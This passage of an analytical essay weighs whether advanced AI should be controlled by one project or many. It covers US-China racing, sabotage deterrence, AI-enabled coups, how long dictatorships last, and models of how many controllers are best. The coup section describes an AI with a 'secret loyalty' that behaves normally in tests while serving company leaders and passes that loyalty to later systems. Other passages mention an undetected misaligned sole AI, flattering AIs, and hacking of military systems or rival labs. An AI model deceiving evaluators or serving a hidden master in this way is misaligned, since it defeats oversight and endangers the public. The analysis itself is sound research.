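A single national project therefore leaves China as a rival and may convince it that the United States is seeking domination. China would also remain a rival if several American companies competed instead, but a government project dedicated to reaching superintelligence first looks more like a weapons program than competing companies do, and it would be a more obvious target.

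The strongest reply is that a government that controls all of its country's advanced AI could promise China a slowdown and carry it out, whereas a government with many private developers would first have to bring them under control. A national project might therefore make a deal easier as well as more necessary, but only if the government were willing to give up winning the AI race, which was its reason for building the project.

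Whether both countries could hold back depends partly on how much each would gain by racing alone. Here are two sets of payoffs for a country, one from Katzke and Futerman and one from *Against racing to AGI*, which uses it to set out the view of people who favor racing:

| Outcome | Katzke and Futerman | People who favor racing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 10 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 2 | 4 |
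| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's column, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, which they call a trust dilemma. They think even the winner of a race would face war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home.

With their payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But they chose the numbers only to rank the outcomes. If racing alone were worth 9 and being the only one to hold back were worth −9, the situation would still be a trust dilemma, but a country would have to be more than 91% sure that its rival would hold back. The case for cooperation then depends on inspections that can provide that confidence.

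### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of attack might keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to dominance. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as preventive sabotage in response to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance.

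Sabotage could start with cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to cut cables, missile strikes or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would disable electronics across a continent. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the ones before it are true:

| Claim | Probability | Reason for doubt |
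|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Its nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | It may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its AI to hardened sites |

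Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that deterrence by sabotage slows AI in this way. This isn't the chance of war, but Delaney's figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China delays American AI and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome in which war would be most likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in four of these confrontations led to nuclear war, and that one nuclear war in ten permanently destroyed most of the future's value. The chance of nuclear war by this route would be about 4%, and the chance of such a catastrophe about 0.4%. War could therefore kill a huge number of people and still add little to the chance of a catastrophe, unless AI produced weapons much worse than today's. A war would also raise the other dangers, because countries at war are unlikely to wait for safety research.

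Critics point out that sabotage has no clear trigger, because a country can approach superintelligence gradually by adding computing power, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event. Delaney replies that an uncertain threat can still deter, and that a country could begin with small acts of sabotage to show what it won't tolerate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a project.

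The threat also works best against a vulnerable project. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants this kind of deterrence should favor data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity. Anyone who wants the United States to win would instead harden its data centers. A well-defended national project would therefore make milder forms of sabotage less effective and leave a frightened rival to choose between accepting defeat and using missiles.

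Other strategists seek stability without threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, whatever course AI takes.

Reassurance faces Fearon's commitment problem because a dominant country could break its promises. Delaney mentions that the United States might solve this by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same restriction. China would have to verify that the restriction was real, and the United States would have to be willing to limit itself.

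### What the United States and China have said

The United States showed signs of both rivalry and cooperation with China on AI in late 2026. Rendall and colleagues recount that in September President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China. The same month, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

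Trump and President Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control." According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this.

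A working incident channel would help most with accidents and misread signals. It would do much less to ease the fear of being overtaken, since neither government agreed to limit how far or how fast its AI may advance. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they blame much of the talk of a race on American companies and officials. If they are right, a crash program in the United States could start the race that its supporters say they have to win.

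### One, two or many great powers

Scholars of international relations have long debated what number of great powers is most peaceful. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a world with two great powers is safer than one with several, because each knows which rival to watch and neither depends on allies who might desert it or drag it into a war. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a world with a single dominant power is safer still, because no other state can hope to challenge it.

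Nuno Monteiro disagreed in 2011. He argued that a dominant power may face no equal but still fights weaker states that have no strong protector. He noted that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. These wars were much smaller than a war between great powers would be, so both men could be right about different kinds of war.

There is too little evidence to settle the question. The modern world has had one period with two superpowers and one with a single superpower, and nuclear weapons existed in both. The Cold War lasted roughly 45 years without a direct war between the superpowers. Even if such wars happened once every 50 years on average, there would be about a 41% chance of seeing none in that time.

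Wohlforth's dominant power is also not a singleton, since the United States after the Cold War couldn't disarm Russia or stop China from growing. A national AI project with a moderate lead would be in a similar position, able to intimidate small states but not to prevent other nuclear powers from fighting it. Several strong AI powers might be closer to today's nuclear balance, which CNAS (2025), a Washington research organization, describes as more volatile now that it involves three leading powers instead of two.

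### Whether a balance could last

Some writers who would accept a single ruler argue that no balance among AI powers can last. During the Cold War, weapons changed slowly enough for each side to learn what the other's could do. An AI that can invent new weapons and design a better AI could overturn the balance within months, so each side would be tempted to strike as soon as it had an advantage.

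These writers think sharing such AI more widely would make things worse. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, while an AI that can improve itself might give its owner a superweapon.

Their worry resembles Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, explains as the possibility that a "recipe for ruin" exists, meaning a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but Nielsen describes some candidates. One is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones, so immune systems might fail to recognize them. Many of the scientists whose research was leading towards mirror bacteria have publicly abandoned it.

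Some people would use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult lacked the skill to use its weapons effectively, and AI could supply that skill. Companies train their AI to refuse dangerous requests, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model much more helpful for producing dangerous viruses.

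If such recipes exist, somebody has to stop people from using them, and the instability argument then counts against broad control. Inspectors might begin with a few large data centers, but as computing becomes more efficient, they would have to watch smaller and smaller sites, and eventually almost everyone. Whoever ran that system could use it to rule, so the attempt to keep AI in many hands could create the single power it was meant to prevent.

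Supporters of broad control might answer that many countries could run the inspections together, using AI inspectors that reveal only whether someone has broken a rule. Nobody has built such a system. But the argument for inspections doesn't favor a national project either, because inspections that stopped at a country's borders would miss foreign weapons. The project would need its rivals' consent, or power over them, to police the whole world.

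The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects several AI powers to last. For one AI to take over, its abilities must double in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up. A two-month lead makes the leader only about 1.4 times as capable if each doubling takes four months, but about 400 times as capable if each takes a week. Millidge notes that training a new model often takes three to six months, and thinks each improvement is probably harder than the last.

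Weaker AIs could also combine against the leader. If the leader had 30% of the world's power and four others had 17.5% each, it could beat any one of them but not all four together. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, where players usually unite against an empire that is growing too strong.

Millidge acknowledges that these predictions are speculative. An AI might learn continuously instead of waiting for a new model, or the leader might hack into its rivals' laboratories and sabotage their training. Even a lasting balance may not be peaceful, since the players in those games often settle into two large alliances that fight each other until the game ends.

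Whether several AI powers could coexist safely depends a good deal on whether defense is easier than attack. Fearon expects AI to favor defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground while better sensors watch them. Defenders can gain in computing too. The seL4 operating-system core is mathematically proven to keep programs apart, so an attacker who breaks into one can't spread to the others. Autonomous vehicles running it withstood a hacking challenge from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

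Defensive technology can also be destabilizing. A perfect missile shield would let its owner attack others without fear of retaliation, so rivals might strike before it was finished. Vaccines, secure software and early detection of new diseases don't have this problem, because protection from a virus doesn't give a country the power to conquer its neighbors. Nielsen warns that a simple weapon can be very hard to defend against, and that institutions may adapt too slowly if AI discovers several such weapons at once.

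Over a long future, how the risk of war changes matters more than how high it starts. A multipolar world with a 10% chance of a ruinous war every century would have a 65% chance of ruin within a thousand years. If better defenses and agreements halved the risk each century, the total chance would never rise above about 19%.

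## Estimate what a single controller might do, and what extra controllers change

A single controller with no rivals would end the danger of war between AI powers. But everyone else would depend on what that controller wanted, and they would have little hope of removing it if it turned out badly. How much a cautious person should fear this depends partly on how the controller would come to power.

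### How a small group could seize power

Coups have always needed soldiers to follow the plotters' orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, warns that AI could remove this check. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and a project that size needs workers who think it is good or at least acceptable, but a leader with a large enough AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone.

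In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the researchers consider the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt such a coup, and they think it could happen even in an established democracy. It could work in several ways:

| Route | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Open loyalty | The military trains its AI to obey the head of state instead of the law |
| Secret loyalty | A company builds an AI that behaves normally in tests but serves the company's leaders, and the AI passes this loyalty on to later systems, including the army's |
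| Hacking | A company or country with a big lead in cyberattacks disables many military systems at once, or takes them over |

A small force might be enough to take over a country. According to 80,000 Hours, a few battalions have sometimes done this by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

Power could also concentrate without a coup. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the unlikely but serious possibility that AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Governments that could fund themselves by taxing a few AI companies would also have less reason to look after their citizens.

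This is speculative, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it may not happen. Perhaps no developer will ever get far enough ahead, and most of today's powerful people would lose from such a takeover, so they have a reason to prevent it. Someone who suspected that an AI was misaligned might hesitate to stage a coup with it. And a group that had taken over one government would still be a long way from ruling the world.

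More AI projects would make an attempted coup more likely but might make a successful one less likely. If each project had a 2% chance of producing an attempt, ten independent projects would have an 18% chance of producing at least one. But a plotter in one of the ten would face nine other projects with AI good enough to expose or resist the coup. If attempts at a lone project always succeeded, ten projects would be safer than one only if the other projects defeated at least nine in ten attempts.

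### Whether a dictatorship could last

A seizure of power would do much less harm if it ended when the dictator died. "The Totalitarian Threat," Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines what ended the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century. It focuses on totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life to remake their people.

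Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because the less ruthless men who replaced them were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan doesn't think economic failure forced the change, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

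They were unwilling partly because they could see an alternative. Senior officials had more contact with foreign countries than ordinary citizens did, and saw that people there were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off to protect its officials' faith, but it would then fall behind its neighbors until they could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no better country to compare it with.

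Having several powers doesn't guarantee an escape from dictatorship either. Caplan points out that a few totalitarian states could divide the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*. None would have a freer neighbor to embarrass it, and each could use the others as enemies to keep its own officials loyal. The protection comes from having at least one free country, so several AI dictatorships might last almost as long as a single one.

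Caplan estimated the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand:

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
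| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

By Caplan's estimates, a single world government makes totalitarianism 250 times as likely as in a world that keeps all its countries. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate of 5% would imply about a 20% chance that the world unites. Caplan admitted his figures involved guesswork, and he wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

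Caplan also made these estimates long before today's AI, which could solve a dictator's problem of finding a reliable successor. He worried about drugs that make people docile, brain scans that reveal doubters within the ruling party, and treatments that keep a dictator alive. 80,000 Hours adds that AI officials could carry out a dictator's wishes forever. But Caplan thought it very unlikely that one country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself for long enough to subjugate the world, though a fast intelligence explosion would make this more likely.

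Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. He also thought that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country or bloc create an undemocratic world government. Caplan disagreed. He expected a world government to begin democratically or not at all, and he saw at least a modest chance that a democratic one would later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. Caplan's argument is stronger if countries would stay independent without a democratic world government, and Bostrom's is stronger if the winner of an AI race would conquer them.

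### Who would rule, and who would advise them

The person who wins absolute power may be much worse than average. Suppose one person in a hundred is vicious enough to make the world miserable. If vicious people are ten times as likely as others to win, the winner has about a 9% chance of being vicious. If they are thirty times as likely, the chance is about 23%.

80,000 Hours expects this effect to be especially strong when somebody seizes power, because a person willing to do that probably has other bad traits. But it acknowledges that a decent person might take power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. If several governments created a project by agreement, its leader would not need to seize power, though people would still compete for the job.

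A dictator also tends to hear only good news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan explains that people in totalitarian countries avoid mentioning a coming disaster because it sounds like disloyalty. Totalitarian governments can deal very effectively with dangers they take seriously, and Stalin got nuclear weapons quickly by making them his top priority. A lone AI project would have time to be careful because it had no rivals, but its staff might be too frightened to tell its head that the newest system was behaving strangely.

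A single controller might rely on one AI for advice, research and policing. If that AI were misaligned, nobody would have an independent system of similar ability to notice the misalignment or resist the AI.

Some people would object to putting even a well-aligned AI in charge. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist and AI safety researcher Boaz Barak argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including the AI itself. He credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances, since its presidents haven't all been saints or geniuses. He accepts that AI is dangerous, but notes that governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies in the 1950s, to justify taking away freedoms in ways people later regretted.

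### The case that secure power improves a ruler

Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, is much more hopeful about a single ruler. If one person had no rivals and an obedient, honest artificial superintelligence (ASI), Herd estimates a 90% to 99% chance that the future would be good or very good, including a substantial chance that it would be nearly ideal. He gives a very bad future a 1% to 10% chance.

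Herd thinks most people are basically good, meaning they wish others well more than they wish them harm. In his view, power has seemed to corrupt people because it has never been safe. Kings had a reason to be brutal because losing the throne could mean torture and death for themselves and their families. He thinks a ruler with an unbeatable AI would have nothing to fear, and so would not have that reason.

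Herd attributes many other abuses to greed. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalized the people of the Congo for rubber, and the United States wanted Native Americans' land. Some Russian nobles treated their serfs worst when they themselves faced financial ruin. Superintelligence could create so much wealth that a ruler could make everybody richer than a king at almost no personal cost. Even a ruler who cared only slightly about strangers would then be generous.

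Herd blames bad information for much of the remaining harm. For example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. Herd thinks a superintelligence would rarely mislead its owner by accident, because it would have to be good at telling truth from fantasy to be so capable. A ruler who wanted flattery would therefore have to ask for it, and would remember having asked.

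Finally, Herd expects the ruler to become a better person. Over decades or centuries of safety, the ruler could hear critics, ask the AI whether they had a point, and correct mistakes. Herd predicts that most people who did this would come to value everyone's freedom and well-being while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. The ruler's initial goals would therefore matter much less than they seem to.

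Herd doesn't call this outcome safe. A ruler might be a sadist who could never be reformed, or a decent person who never recognized that some AIs could suffer. Herd would prefer a slowdown, or an AI with good values of its own rather than one that obeys someone. He favors a single ruler over many AI powers partly because he doubts that a balance among them would last. He also thinks each additional project adds another chance of building a misaligned AI, and without that danger he would be undecided between one and many.

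### What past rulers show

Herd's essay grew out of a written debate with a blogger who drew the opposite lesson from history. Leopold treated Belgians well while his agents were brutalizing the Congolese, and the blogger concluded that the difference was how much power Leopold had over each people. A ruler with superintelligence would have even more power over everyone. The ruler might not need anyone's labor, but the United States didn't need Native Americans' labor either, and that didn't protect them.

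The comparison is suggestive, but Leopold also had far more to gain from mistreating the Congolese, because the Congo had rubber. So we can't tell from the comparison how he would have treated them if he had wanted nothing from them.

The totalitarian governments Caplan describes are a better test of Herd's theory because greed and fear explain less of their cruelty. Caplan reports that they killed more than 100 million civilians. He thinks they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers' cause. Unlimited wealth and safety wouldn't remove that motive, because a ruler who wanted everyone to share one religion or ideology would still have to overcome the people who refused.

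Stalin and Mao also ruled for decades without a serious threat from inside their countries, and the killing declined sharply only when other men took over. If security made rulers kinder, we would expect more improvement within a single reign. Herd can reply that both men were mortal and still had powerful foreign enemies, so neither was as safe as the ruler he imagines. But that also means no direct evidence supports his theory, as he recognizes.

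Herd's claim about bad information is partly right. He says that most deaths under dictators came from error, and that mismanaged famines killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. Caplan attributes 65 million civilian deaths to Maoist China, 25 million to the Nazis and 20 million to the Soviet Union. The famine during Mao's Great Leap Forward accounts for 30 million of the Chinese deaths, and better information might have saved many of those people. But the Nazis alone killed nearly that many, so deliberate killing was far too common for Herd's ratio to be right.

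Democracy may prevent famine even without better technology. Herd's opponent pointed to India, where repeated famines killed millions under British rule and none on that scale occurred after independence. This is evidence for making rulers answer to their people, but it is little help in deciding how many organizations should build AI, because a single project could answer to voters and several projects could each answer to a dictator.

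The two also disagreed about whether a ruler would want honest advice. Herd's opponent expects rulers to demand an AI that never contradicts them, just as they have preferred officials who agree with them. Such a ruler might gradually come to see other people as less important or less real. Herd expects the ruler to be curious enough to want the truth. Neither has evidence about anyone who could choose between a perfect critic and a perfect flatterer, but current AI systems often flatter their users, as Herd admits.

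A commenter on Herd's essay argued that decent people refuse to hurt others even when they could gain from it, so rulers who hurt people for small gains aren't decent, and removing the temptation doesn't make them so. Herd answered that a ruler with unlimited wealth would not profit from hurting people, and that having slightly more empathy than cruelty would be enough. But such a ruler could still want admiration or obedience, which are harder to get from people who are free to withhold them.

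Herd's range for the chance of tyranny includes some values that a cautious person should accept and others that they shouldn't. In the earlier example of a predictable single project, Buchak's rule favored the project only if the chance of a tyranny as bad as the best future is good was below about 4.6%. If Herd's "very bad" futures are that bad, the rule would favor the single project in that example at a 1% chance but not at a 10% chance.

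### Five rulers instead of one

Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because combining several people's wishes would dilute a monster's wishes. This works only if no member can act without the others.

Suppose each potential ruler has a 5% chance of being vicious:

| Arrangement | Chance that vicious people can decide |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 5% |
| Five independent people who decide by majority | 0.1% |
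| Five independent people, any of whom could seize control | 23% |
| Five people who decide by majority, with a 50% chance that all share the same character | 2.6% |

The second row shows a large gain and the third a large loss, although the people are the same. The group would be much safer than one ruler if the AI obeyed only its joint decisions, but more dangerous than one ruler if any member could turn the AI against the others.

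The last row is more realistic for people who take power together, because Forethought expects them to be alike. They might all work for the same AI company, for example. Adding more people from the same group wouldn't help much, because the figure couldn't fall below 2.5% however many joined. A few people from different countries and political parties could be a better safeguard than a thousand people from one company.

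Several rulers with different views could also challenge one another. Forethought worries that a lone dictator would live among people who depended on him and wouldn't argue with him. It expects most of the benefit to come from having tens or hundreds of powerholders instead of one, or several different groups instead of a single like-minded one. But to challenge one another, the rulers would have to spend time together instead of retreating to loyal friends and flattering AIs.

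### Bodhisattvas, rivals and destroyers

Tens or hundreds of controllers may be enough to provide good arguments, but they would probably not include anyone very rare. In Forethought's model of moral diversity, the value of the future depends mainly on a few unusual people. Here are the four types of powerholder, with rates chosen for illustration:

| Type | What they want | How common |
|---|---|---|
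| Bodhisattvas | To fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings, which the model treats as the correct goal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rivals | To use the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves | 1 in 10,000 |
| Easygoers | A good life in and around our own galaxy | Almost everyone |
| Destroyers | Something that would ruin the future for everyone else | 1 in 100,000 |

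The controllers buy the resources of space at an auction. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies but care little about distant ones, so bodhisattvas and rivals can buy those cheaply. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the future is worth B/(B+R), where 1 is the best possible. It is worth 0 if there are no bodhisattvas or at least one destroyer.

With N controllers drawn independently, the expected value is approximately

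(1 − e^(−0.0002N))/2 × e^(−0.00001N)

The first exponential, e^(−0.0002N), is the chance that the group contains neither a bodhisattva nor a rival. If it contains at least one of either, the bodhisattvas get half the resources on average, because the two types are equally common. The last factor is the chance that the group contains no destroyer.

The standard deviation in the next table is the square root of the variance, so it measures how far the outcome typically falls from the average:

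| Controllers | Average, without destroyers | Standard deviation, without destroyers | Chance of at least one destroyer | Average, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 10% | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 63% | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0 |

Up to several thousand controllers, the average rises quickly because each new controller is another chance to include a bodhisattva. By 100,000, the group almost certainly includes bodhisattvas or rivals, and extra controllers only bring the split between them closer to half and half. Going from 100,000 to a million cuts the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.04 but leaves the average at 0.50, so only a risk-averse person would gain from the change.

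Destroyers make large groups dangerous, so the average peaks at about 0.41 with roughly 15,000 controllers. For a cautious person with square-root utility, the best number is about 20,000, so caution favors slightly broader control here but doesn't justify a million controllers.

The best number of controllers depends heavily on how common bodhisattvas and rivals are, which nobody knows. Forethought's rough estimate for bodhisattvas ranges from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million. If bodhisattvas and rivals were each 1 in 100, about 380 controllers would be best. If each were 1 in a million, the best number would be about 91,000, and the average would never rise above about 0.03.

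The model also assumes that what happens in distant galaxies matters far more than life in our own. A lone ruler has an expected value of only 0.0001 because the ruler is almost certainly an easygoer, and the model assigns almost no value to a pleasant life for everyone nearby. Someone who mainly wants people to live well in this galaxy would have much less reason to prefer 10,000 controllers to one kind ruler, and should worry more about the chance that the ruler is cruel.

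Forethought doubts that one person could do as much damage as the destroyers in the model. A destroyer might start a wasteful race to grab the resources of space, or deliberately trigger false vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy the universe. A reckless controller might also threaten to do so to extort concessions. But the other controllers would probably anticipate the danger, and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable promise not to do these things.

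If these precautions stopped nine in ten destroyers, the best number of controllers would rise to about 27,000 and the average to 0.48. But controllers who could stop anyone from leaving the solar system would already have a common rule and the power to enforce it. The model therefore supports many people sharing control under binding rules more than it supports many fully independent AI powers. It also leaves out war and racing among the controllers, which would further lower the average for large groups.

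Based on its models, Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. It suspects the true number is higher because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who seize it. A group of 10,000 could govern a single AI project together, so the estimate supports including many different people more than having many competing projects.

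### When any one controller can act alone

Well-meaning controllers can also cause harm if each can act without the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but judge it imperfectly. If any member can take some drastic step alone, the group will take it too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everybody.

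In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and imported them for hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed huge areas of farmland. Austin's decision was enough to cause this, no matter how many others had judged the idea unwise or never considered it.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the action is good. If N people can act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.84^N:

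| Who can act | Chance that the harmful action happens |
|---|---|
| One person | 16% |
| Any one of four people | 50% |
| Any one of twenty people | 97% |
| Five people who decide by majority vote | 3% |

A single controller is safer than four who can each act alone, but five who decide by majority vote are safer than either. Voting helps because independent errors tend to cancel out, so a majority is right more often than one person. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most mistaken judgment. For example, a developer who sincerely believed that a new superintelligence was safe could release it even if every other developer thought it was dangerous.

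Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their information before deciding, hold a vote, or follow laws that assign the decision to someone. Even without communicating, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. If good and bad ideas are equally likely and everyone's estimates are as noisy as in the example, each person in a group of four should act only if they estimate the idea's value at +1 or more, rather than anything above 0.

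Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If five AI powers could each veto a useful safety rule, and each independently had a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there would be a 58% chance that at least one blocked it. The United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution, has a similar weakness. A group that shares control of AI would therefore do better to require a majority than to let any member act alone or block the rest.

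But people who act alone have sometimes done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest that a vote could include people outside the group, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

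His example applies directly to AI-enabled coups. An employee who found a secret loyalty in a company's AI might be the only person willing to expose it, and the colleagues who would vote on whether to expose it might be part of the plot. So a rule that requires a majority to approve releasing a dangerous AI should still allow one person to warn the public about an abuse of power.

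## Check whether each proposal removes the risk it cites

People who want one project to control AI usually cite a particular danger, such as a race between companies, theft by foreign spies or a chief executive with too much power. Their plans can leave that danger in place or swap it for another. To judge a plan, we need to know who would control the AI, which rivals would remain, what would check the controllers' power, and whether anyone could undo the arrangement.

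### A national project

In *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading American laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies might work as contractors, as Boeing does for the military, and sell civilian products once the dangerous period was over.

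Aschenbrenner thinks private companies can't protect their work from Chinese spies, and that their chief executives would have power comparable to commanding a nuclear arsenal. He also thinks competition might push them through an intelligence explosion without stopping for safety. A government project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to take precautions.

The race with China would continue, and Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win it. He describes the resulting dilemma, in which alignment tests look worrying enough to justify a three-month delay, but spies report that China has stolen the AI and is racing ahead. A company with a close rival faces much the same choice between delaying and keeping up.

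To restrain the project, Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders. He wants the Senate to confirm key officials because even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He points out that the US military could already seize power and hasn't. But if the army were automated and obeyed the president, there would be no generals to refuse illegal orders.

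In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a national program the first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reports. The commission wanted Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to The Washington Times (2024). It worries that China will get there first, but the program would reduce that danger only if it sped up the United States more than it sped up China. A pause would also be hard to justify in a program whose purpose is to race.

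A merger alone would not keep spies out. A national project that used today's supply chain could install Chinese components built for surveillance or sabotage, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), and moving that supply chain to the United States would take years.

Good organization could prevent some mistakes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team, separate from the people who manage the risk, to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. It also recommends plans for military threats, theft and an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures would do less to stop a project head who could dismiss the team and ignore the plans.

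### What merging the Western projects would change

In a 2024 Forethought note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask whether there should be just one Western AGI project. They define centralizing as merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leader, and they examine how it would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power.

One project would have no Western competitors, so it would have less reason to hurry. Davidson and Hadshar think the gain would be smaller than this suggests, because teams within the project could still race each other and the government could regulate separate companies instead. Competition also has some benefits, since companies inspect each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

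The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling computing power might give the United States a larger lead, and a country with a larger lead can afford to pause when AI becomes most dangerous. Speeding up early could therefore allow a slowdown later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. Here is how the lead might change, with dates chosen for illustration:

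| What happens | United States reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American companies compete | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| They merge and speed up | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| They merge and speed up, and so does China | 18 months | 22 months | 4 months |
| They merge, and bureaucracy slows them down | 28 months | 30 months | 2 months |

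In the third row, AGI arrives sooner and the United States has less time to pause than if it had done nothing. Even the 12-month lead helps only if leaders use it to pause. Davidson and Hadshar think a government that had merged the companies to beat China would find pausing politically harder.

Information security also depends on how rivals react. A single project would give thieves fewer places to steal an AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It would also have more money and closer help from the government. But China would have a stronger motive to steal from it and might start sooner, before the project's defenses were ready. Spies could also have more people to recruit if, for example, three laboratories of 100 people merged into a project with a staff of 1,000.

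Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging AI projects would probably do more to keep AI from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill and the motive to get past strong defenses.

They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would gather more resources than any of several separate projects, and no Western rival could expose its wrongdoing. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president's attention would not be split among several projects. Ordinary people and businesses might lose access to the best AI, since the project would not need to sell it to keep up with competitors.

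Careful design could limit these harms. For example, the project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then let several companies adapt and sell its systems. The law could forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. But Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring such rules. A monopoly that sells its AI because of a policy can change the policy, since it doesn't have to sell to survive as a competing company does.

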